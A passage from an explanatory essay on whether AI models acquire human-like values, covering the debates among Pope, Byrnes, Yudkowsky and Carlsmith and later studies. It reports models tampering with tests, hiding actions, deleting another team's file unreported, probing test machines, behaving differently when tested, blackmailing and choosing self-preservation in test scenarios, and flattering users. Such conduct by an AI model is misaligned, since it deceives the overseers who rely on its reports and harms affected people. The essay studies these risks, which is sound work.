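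Filan objected that separated twins often have similar preferences. Pope replied that he isn't claiming people are born as blank slates, and that he expects about half of the variation in most traits to be genetic. He thinks genes mostly work by setting rewards. Someone whose genes make sugar especially rewarding, for example, will probably learn to like sweets. Pope found it harder to explain how genes could affect how religious a person is, but he suggested that people might differ in how rewarding they find awe.

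An experiment with rats suggests that genes can do more than this. Researchers sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that made their bodies react as if they badly lacked salt. The rats went straight to the sprayer, even though it had never rewarded them.

Pope thinks the rats' genes had set up a part of the brain to predict the taste of salt. In his account, this part learned to respond to the sprayer during the rats' lives, and an inborn rule then made anything that predicted salt attractive when the body needed it. If he is right, genes can use a learned concept even if they don't specify where the brain stores it, provided the concept is linked to something the body can detect. That limits Turner's argument, because inborn drives could then respond to quite complicated things, including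 other people.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it learns as the brain does, thinks people are kind mainly because evolution gave them drives to care about others and fit in. In 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose wrote that adults shape children into kind people with role models, rewards and punishments. Byrnes found this almost as absurd as saying that parents give a child's heart its four chambers. Written as a program, the drives behind compassion might take hundreds of lines, and nobody knows what those lines are.

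Developers of language models have not written anything equivalent to humans' inborn drives. In post-training, they often reward answers that people rate highly, but Byrnes argues that this teaches a model what adults like without giving it the drives that led them to like it. He compares this to learning what an adult finds funny, which has little to do with the inborn mechanism that makes a baby laugh.

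Byrnes also argues that people and models imitate for different reasons. A child copies someone because the child wants to, and may stop wanting to. A model that has only been pretrained outputs the text it predicts will come next, with no desire to imitate anyone. A model could therefore write like a kind person without having acquired kindness the way a child does.

Turner and Pope's partial answer is that the evolutionary reasons for empathy don't explain how a brain produces it. Researchers can study the brain's mechanism and perhaps build something like it, just as the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without repeating the evolution of birds. This is a good reason to study people, but it doesn't help much with predicting the values of today's models, because they may lack the mechanism.

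Byrnes is himself trying to build on human drives, focusing on two that he calls sympathy and approval. Sympathy makes people want others to feel good. In a very powerful system, that drive alone could lead to a world in which everyone lies strapped to a table on a heroin drip. Approval makes people want others to think well of them, and later makes them want to think well of themselves, so they learn to respect what others want. He expects the two drives to be safer together, but finds their combined effects hard to predict.

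Byrnes and Pope agree that human values are worth studying, and disagree mainly about which machines the results apply to. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to learn more like brains than current language models do. If they instead resemble current models, he finds many of both the optimistic and the pessimistic arguments plausible.

### How varied could AI minds be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, pictures all possible minds as points in a sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny region. If we built a mind at a random point in the sphere, it would almost certainly be nothing like ours.

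Pope replied in 2023 that developers don't choose minds at random. They can build only those that some workable learning process produces from available data, most of which comes from text that people wrote. He pictures the realistic possibilities as many thin, tangled strands with vast empty spaces between them. He expects human minds to be more spread out along these strands than we would think, since most AI systems learn from similar text while people have very different lives.

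As evidence, he cites a study in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 quantities. In other work, researchers joined parts of separately trained models without retraining them. Both results suggest that networks with similar training end up much alike.

AI systems could all resemble one another and still be very different from people. When Geirhos and colleagues compared errors in image recognition, two networks with very different architectures agreed closely with each other and hardly at all with people. Training on human text should bring AI systems closer to us, but people who read the same books can also want very different things.

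The usual argument for expecting strange goals is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of asking an AI to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to its cells, without destroying the world. Pope doubts that anyone could train a system to care about only this, and nobody could raise a child that way either. In his experience, how easily developers can give a model a tendency depends on how many examples of it they have. There are countless examples of people helping each other, but none of people copying strawberries cell by cell.

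Pope also distrusts the thesis because he thinks people arrived at it by examining their own minds. Filan asked whether introspection should be a good method if brains and networks are so similar. Pope answered that networks are bad at explaining themselves, and that introspection shows people their present thoughts, while the question is how training produces a mind.

His point about examples is strongest for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a result that nobody has shown the model how to reach, and the model may find its own method. A coding model rewarded when its program passes tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Some people would do that too, but the model would have learned it from the reward, whether or not its training text contained examples. The more developers rely on such rewards, the less we can use human text to predict the values a model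 will develop.

### Would human-like values survive great power?

Even if an AI system acquired values exactly as people do, it might not stay decent in a very different situation. People usually deal with others about as powerful as themselves, and they treat animals, which are much weaker, far worse. Critics of Turner and Pope's argument suggest imagining a person who has had unlimited power since birth and has learned that destroying opponents settles any dispute, and few of us would trust such a person.

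Defenders reply that some people care about the weak. Many vegans, for example, give up food they enjoy for the sake of animals that can do nothing for them in return. If researchers understood how people come to care in this way, they might produce the same concern in a machine. The principles of flight that birds use also work for aircraft, which can lift far more than any bird.

This reply shows that concern for weaker beings is possible, but forecasting AI values also requires knowing how common that concern is. If an AI system acquired the values of a typical person, it might treat people the way a typical person treats chickens. The comparison with aircraft also depends on engineers knowing which principles carry over, and nobody has an equally good theory of kindness.

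### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case against expecting human-like values in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), they argue that training rewards behaviour, and many strange drives could produce the same behaviour, so an AI system will end up with a tangle of alien drives. In their view, the world it would most like would be worthless to us, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it.

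Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, yet people invented condoms. They also love ice cream, which didn't exist when their tastes evolved. By analogy, developers should not expect an AI system to want what they trained it to do.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that comparing AI training to evolution is misleading. They point out that evolution can change only genes, which hold none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts the network's own connections. Training is therefore more like a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks it is wrong to charge interest on loans, for example, will very probably think so too.

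Pope had similarly argued that modern people like ice cream because eating it rewarded them. They are new learners, not ancestral humans who learned to love gazelle meat and then switched to ice cream when it became available. Carlsmith adds that evolution could not have aimed people at spreading their genes, since for most of history nobody had that concept. A language model, however, learns what honesty and helpfulness are during pretraining, so later training can build on those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a model could fully understand honesty and still not care about it.

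The two sides also disagree about how to interpret what models have already done. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident as evidence that AI systems "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed in tests. Several models chose to kill a person to save themselves in a scenario invented by Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide.

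Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They see the list as better evidence for human drives in language models than for alien ones.

The incidents are weak evidence for either view. A model that has learned from human text will probably misbehave in ways that people have written about, whatever is going on inside it. Broad labels such as "cheating" can also hide differences, just as "carrying errors" did in arithmetic. Testing whether models cheat in the same circumstances as people and stop for the same reasons would be more informative. For example, a person who cheats to impress an employer would usually stop if the employer said an honest failure was fine.

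Yudkowsky and Soares don't count an AI's friendly behaviour as strong evidence of good values, because developers train models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour in this way. They say we shouldn't believe that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone unless we have specific evidence. They are right to warn against a theory that no good behaviour could ever count as evidence against. But we trust the colleague partly because we know that people have similar brains and drives, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems resemble us in this way.

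Carlsmith criticises people who treat every bad incident as evidence that AI is hard to make safe but learn nothing from the many times it behaves well. He notes that models have so far mostly misbehaved for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding being shut down. Even so, some of the private reasoning that models have written in tests strikes him as creepy, and he thinks it quite plausible that their motivations are alien underneath.

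Having human drives would not be enough to make a powerful system safe. One reader of the EA Forum version of the essay objected that a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous, since people want different things and are often selfish.

### Does safe AI need human-like motivations?

Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, argues that it might not. By "human-like" he means that a motivation uses concepts as people understand them, even if no person has that motivation. A machine motivated only to make paperclips would count, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched ours.

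He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that small flaws could be disastrous in a system that reshapes the whole future according to its own values. But he doesn't think developers should build such a system. He would prefer one that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power. Its idea of a perfect world would matter less, because it wouldn't be trying to bring that world about.

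To show how alien motivations could still be good enough, he imagines one AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty". The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. The second system is dangerous only if it encounters one of those cases and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, might disagree about strange hypothetical lies, but we could still trust both of them with money.

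Small alterations to a picture, for example, can fool an image classifier when they would not fool a person. Classifiers therefore probably don't recognise cats as we do, but they still recognise most new pictures of cats. Carlsmith suspects that refusing to seize power is more like recognising a cat in a new picture than like producing the most cat-like picture possible. A system that searches for the most cat-like picture will find pictures that it mistakes for cats, but it will rarely encounter them if it only has to say whether an ordinary photograph contains a cat.

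This reasoning is less reassuring for a system that is also pursuing an ambitious goal, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Suppose the system's aversion to breaking rules leads it to reject 99% of harmful plans. A single harmful plan then has a 1% chance of getting through, but if the system searches through 1,000 of them for a way to reach its goal, about ten will get through, and it needs only one. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit what a system can do, as well as what it wants to do. He also worries that a system might behave well in tests to hide its aims, and he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems with alien drives.

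If Carlsmith is right, developers most need to predict whether a system that follows instructions in safe tests will still follow them when it could seize power. Human-like motivations would make this easier to predict, because we are better at guessing how a familiar concept will apply in a new case. But developers can also get evidence by training a system in some situations and testing it in others, which doesn't require the system to resemble a person.

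A close resemblance to human values could even be a disadvantage. People resist being killed or brainwashed, so a system with typical human values might resist being shut down or retrained. Carlsmith adds that, on the traditional argument for AI risk, even a system with perfect long-term values would take over if it easily could, because it could then do more good.

Knowledge of people could still help predict whether a system will keep to its rules. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that people follow moral rules largely because they want to approve of themselves, and that this desire grows out of inborn rewards for thinking and acting in ways that others would approve of. A model rewarded mostly for results might learn the same rules only superficially, and look for ways around them as it becomes more capable. This is a new form of Byrnes's objection, and it applies even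 if nobody needs the system to share human goals.

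## Tests of whether models acquire values as people do

If language models acquire values roughly as people do, knowledge of people should help us predict what models do. Several studies since 2025 let us check this. Few of them tested people alongside the models, so the comparison often relies on everyday knowledge of people.

The studies also measure different things. Alice may say that she values honesty. Handing back the extra change when a cashier makes a mistake is better evidence, but it doesn't settle what she would do if she could secretly take a fortune. A study can likewise measure what a model says, what it does in conditions like those it was trained in, or what it does in new conditions. Forecasts about powerful AI systems depend mostly on behaviour in new conditions, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

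### Are models' preferences consistent?

People's preferences are fairly consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk will usually prefer tea to milk. People also tend to favour themselves and their own country, and they discount delayed rewards hyperbolically.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such patterns in 23 models. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, and the researchers repeated the question with the order swapped. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² that best fit the choices:

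P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other option's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The first two results match the prediction based on humans. The largest models' preferences were very consistent. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea, compared with 25% for random choices. When models chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, a hyperbolic curve fit the larger models' choices better than the smaller models' choices.

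The models' preferences were less human. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, which few people of any nationality would have reason to accept. Its choices also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which resembles human selfishness. But they also ranked the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans, which people don't usually do.

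*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) questions whether these rankings exist outside the test. It repeated the comparison of countries with and without a neutral answer. A ranking appeared when the model had to take a side, and the paper concludes that such preferences are largely a product of the question format. People's answers also depend on wording, so this doesn't make the models unlike people. But someone who really valued one nation's lives ten times as much as another's would presumably still do so when allowed to stay neutral.

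Models are also less consistent with amounts than with simple choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had models estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' estimates didn't follow this rule, and no single utility function could reproduce them. However, the models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues.

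### Do preferences affect what models do?

People usually work harder for a cause they care about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They worked out how each of seven models ranked a set of outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, supposedly for a competition. The prompt named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the work won, chosen from near the top or near the bottom of the model's ranking.

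Other language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced them. This table shows how often they preferred the text from the first prompt in each pair, ignoring ties:

| Prompts compared | First preferred |
|---|---|
| A cause the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
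| A harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. A professional who always does their best would also ignore the cause, but the models improved when urged to try harder, and such a person wouldn't. The drop in quality for harmful causes looks more like a person deliberately putting in less effort. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that post-training had probably taught models to avoid, so the drop may not reflect a preference that the models picked up from people.

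Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, came closer to measuring behaviour by making 20 models start on whichever task they chose. The models avoided boring work and disliked giving bad news, as we would expect based on people.

To test for boredom, the researchers let models choose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even after the researchers accounted for output length. This difference was larger in more capable models.

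For bad news, the researchers had models choose which of two questions to answer. They scored features of the questions on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome scored 310 points lower, other things being equal. That corresponds to this probability of being chosen over an otherwise similar question:

1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) = 14%

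Wang and colleagues also report that models seek "leisure". They let models write freely, then made up questions that would lead to similar text. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine kinds of real question. This is weaker evidence of a human-like preference, because a model may simply favour questions whose answers it is already likely to write. That would be more like GPT-4's tendency to produce probable text when decoding ciphers than like a desire for leisure.

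Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, so these rewards don't easily explain why models dislike such tasks. The dislike could come from people's complaints about boring work in the text they were trained on. Running the same test on models before post-training would show whether the dislike was already there.

### Whose moral judgments do models match?

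Children mostly learn right and wrong from the people around them. If models learn morality from text in a similar way, their judgments in each language should resemble those of its speakers.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave models dilemmas in several languages that native speakers had already judged. The models' decisions changed with the language, but had only sparse and inconsistent links to native speakers' moral values. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that they made the world's moral views look more uniform than they are. Their answers were fairly liberal, in line with Western, educated, rich societies, and models trained on many languages did no better than those trained on one. Some of the models were as old as GPT-2, so these results are weak evidence about the newest ones.

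Models' political preferences show a similar pattern. Mazeika and colleagues measured models' preferences over 150 US policies and compared them with politicians' views, as simulated by another model. Most of the models clustered closely, which the researchers describe as consistent with earlier reports that models give left-leaning answers. They suspect that overlapping pretraining data makes models' values converge, but similar post-training at different companies could have the same effect.

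*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, and that models change their moral justifications to suit who the user appears to be. If they do, asking whose morals a model has may be the wrong question, because the answer depends partly on the user.

People often fail to live up to the values they profess, and here the models did resemble them. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, professed values only weakly matched the values shown in decisions. But the models' decisions across 3,000 real-life dilemmas were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair. People rarely agree so closely about moral dilemmas. The paper also finds a close match between models and people, but only in aggregate, so they could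 still disagree about individual dilemmas.

### When one bad habit spreads

If a programmer started hiding security flaws in customers' code, we wouldn't expect this to make the programmer want to take over the world. But if we learned that a stranger had been doing it, we would suspect the stranger of other kinds of dishonesty too.

Learning to write insecure code can change a model much more than it would change a human programmer. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write such code in response to ordinary requests also led it to express a desire to harm people or take over the world (recounted in Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

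In Marks and colleagues' account, models learn characters in pretraining because predicting text by and about many people requires learning to imitate them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like. Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues used to predict GPT-4's cipher errors, shows how much one example can matter.

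Suppose the network initially assigns a 98% probability to the assistant being careful and 2% to it being malicious. A careful assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the two possibilities are about equally likely, because 0.98 × 0.01 roughly equals 0.02 × 0.50. Real training works through many small changes, but the calculation shows how a narrow habit could affect unrelated behaviour.

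This is closer to how we judge strangers than to how a person's character develops. Marks and colleagues describe another experiment that makes the difference clearer. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then stated that the United States has 38 states. A text that uses such names may well be from the 19th century, but a person who learns them from a grandparent doesn't start to believe that it's the 19th century. The shared-data explanation therefore fits better than the idea that models and people develop in the same way, although knowing which traits go together in people would still help to predict what spreads.

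Marks and colleagues cite a study that found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that could strengthen or weaken the misconduct. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotes from morally questionable characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer a model after post-training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. What a model has already learned seems to influence where the misconduct appears.

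### Learning from characters in stories

Reading about a vengeful person doesn't usually make the reader vengeful, though people do copy those they identify with. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the effect of stories on GPT-4.1 by training it to write 6,000 of them, all about human characters. In 100 of these, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice.

After training that included those 100 stories, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of new conversations in which the user insulted it, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so when the user stayed polite.

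In another experiment, the researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which helpers gave good advice but seemed, from their body language alone, to dislike spreadsheets. After training, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often.

The assistant copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, which looks like how a child chooses a role model. But when instructions made the model play someone unhelpful, it copied the unhelpful characters more. So the stories may have changed the model's predictions about any character of a given type. The assistant also copied characters from elite universities more than others, even though their universities played no part in the stories.

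*Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with Marks and colleagues' account. The stories contained no AI characters, and writing about someone vengeful is weak evidence that the writer is vengeful. The network may not separate the assistant from the characters it writes about as clearly as novelists separate themselves from theirs.

A person's values also come from a single life, while an assistant may combine traits from many people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that such an assistant might value things nobody intended.

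### Does permission make cheating harmless?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model that cheating was allowed reduced this other misbehavior. A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

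Marks and colleagues describe the same effect with insecure code. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the model learned to write it without becoming broadly misaligned. Bayes' rule can account for this too. If careful and malicious assistants would both do as asked 90% of the time, an example of insecure code leaves the odds of a careful assistant to a malicious one at 98 to 2.

Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Children praised for bullying learn to bully, but children praised for playing a bully in a school play learn to act. The comparison explains the idea well, but they don't test it, and it leaves out an important difference. Nobody gets hurt in the play and the child knows it is pretend, whereas a model with permission to cheat on a coding task still actually cheats.

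An employee whose boss allows everyone to pad their expenses is a closer match. The employee might still feel honest and behave well elsewhere, or might come to see padding as normal and start doing it in other jobs. Both are plausible, so the human comparison doesn't clearly predict what Anthropic found.

Another, less reassuring explanation is that the model learns to misbehave only when something reminds it of the permission. The title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes the more general claim that common interventions can hide misconduct behind "contextual triggers". If so, the model differs from an actor who has played a bully, who doesn't start bullying people when something reminds him of the role.

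To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train one model with a sentence that permits cheating and another with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather. If permission works by changing what cheating implies about the assistant's character, the weather sentence shouldn't help. If any sentence can become a trigger, both sentences should reduce the spread of misconduct, and the misconduct should return when the sentence used in training reappears.

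### How much does post-training change cheating?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a model had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

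| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, even though all these developers rely heavily on text that people wrote. Even among Google's models, the highest rate is nearly eight times the lowest. Human-written text alone therefore doesn't determine how often models cheat. Differences in post-training most likely explain the variation.

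The models also differ in size, ability and pretraining, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how much post-training contributes. A cleaner test would be to give copies of one pretrained model different post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors* concludes that pretraining sets a model's character and post-training adjusts how strongly it shows. Cheating could work the same way, with models learning the methods from human text and post-training largely determining how often they use them.

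Gray Swan's published results don't include people, so we don't know which of these rates is closest to a human one. Some people would never cheat on such tasks and others would cheat whenever they could, so we couldn't have predicted from human behavior whether to expect 0.8% or 62.8%.

The rate also depends on the task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

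People usually cheat less when someone forbids it and threatens a penalty, and the 22 models tested in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) mostly did the same. On 23 hacking puzzles, their cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

Warnings increased cheating in four of the models. But the study had 1,518 runs, or one for each combination of model, puzzle and prompt. With only 23 runs per model under each prompt, some of these increases could be due to chance. More worryingly, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test. A student who isn't allowed to look up the answers and searches the teacher's desk instead has followed the wording of a rule without accepting the reason for it.

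*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about bigger ones. We reason this way about people when we wouldn't give the keys to the safe to a cashier who pockets coins. The experiments on how misconduct spreads give some support for applying this reasoning to models.

The reverse inference, from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour elsewhere, is riskier. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on documents stating that it adds certain notes to its code only during tests. The model then added them when it could tell it was being tested. A low cheating rate would be more reassuring if it stayed low in tasks the model couldn't distinguish from real work.
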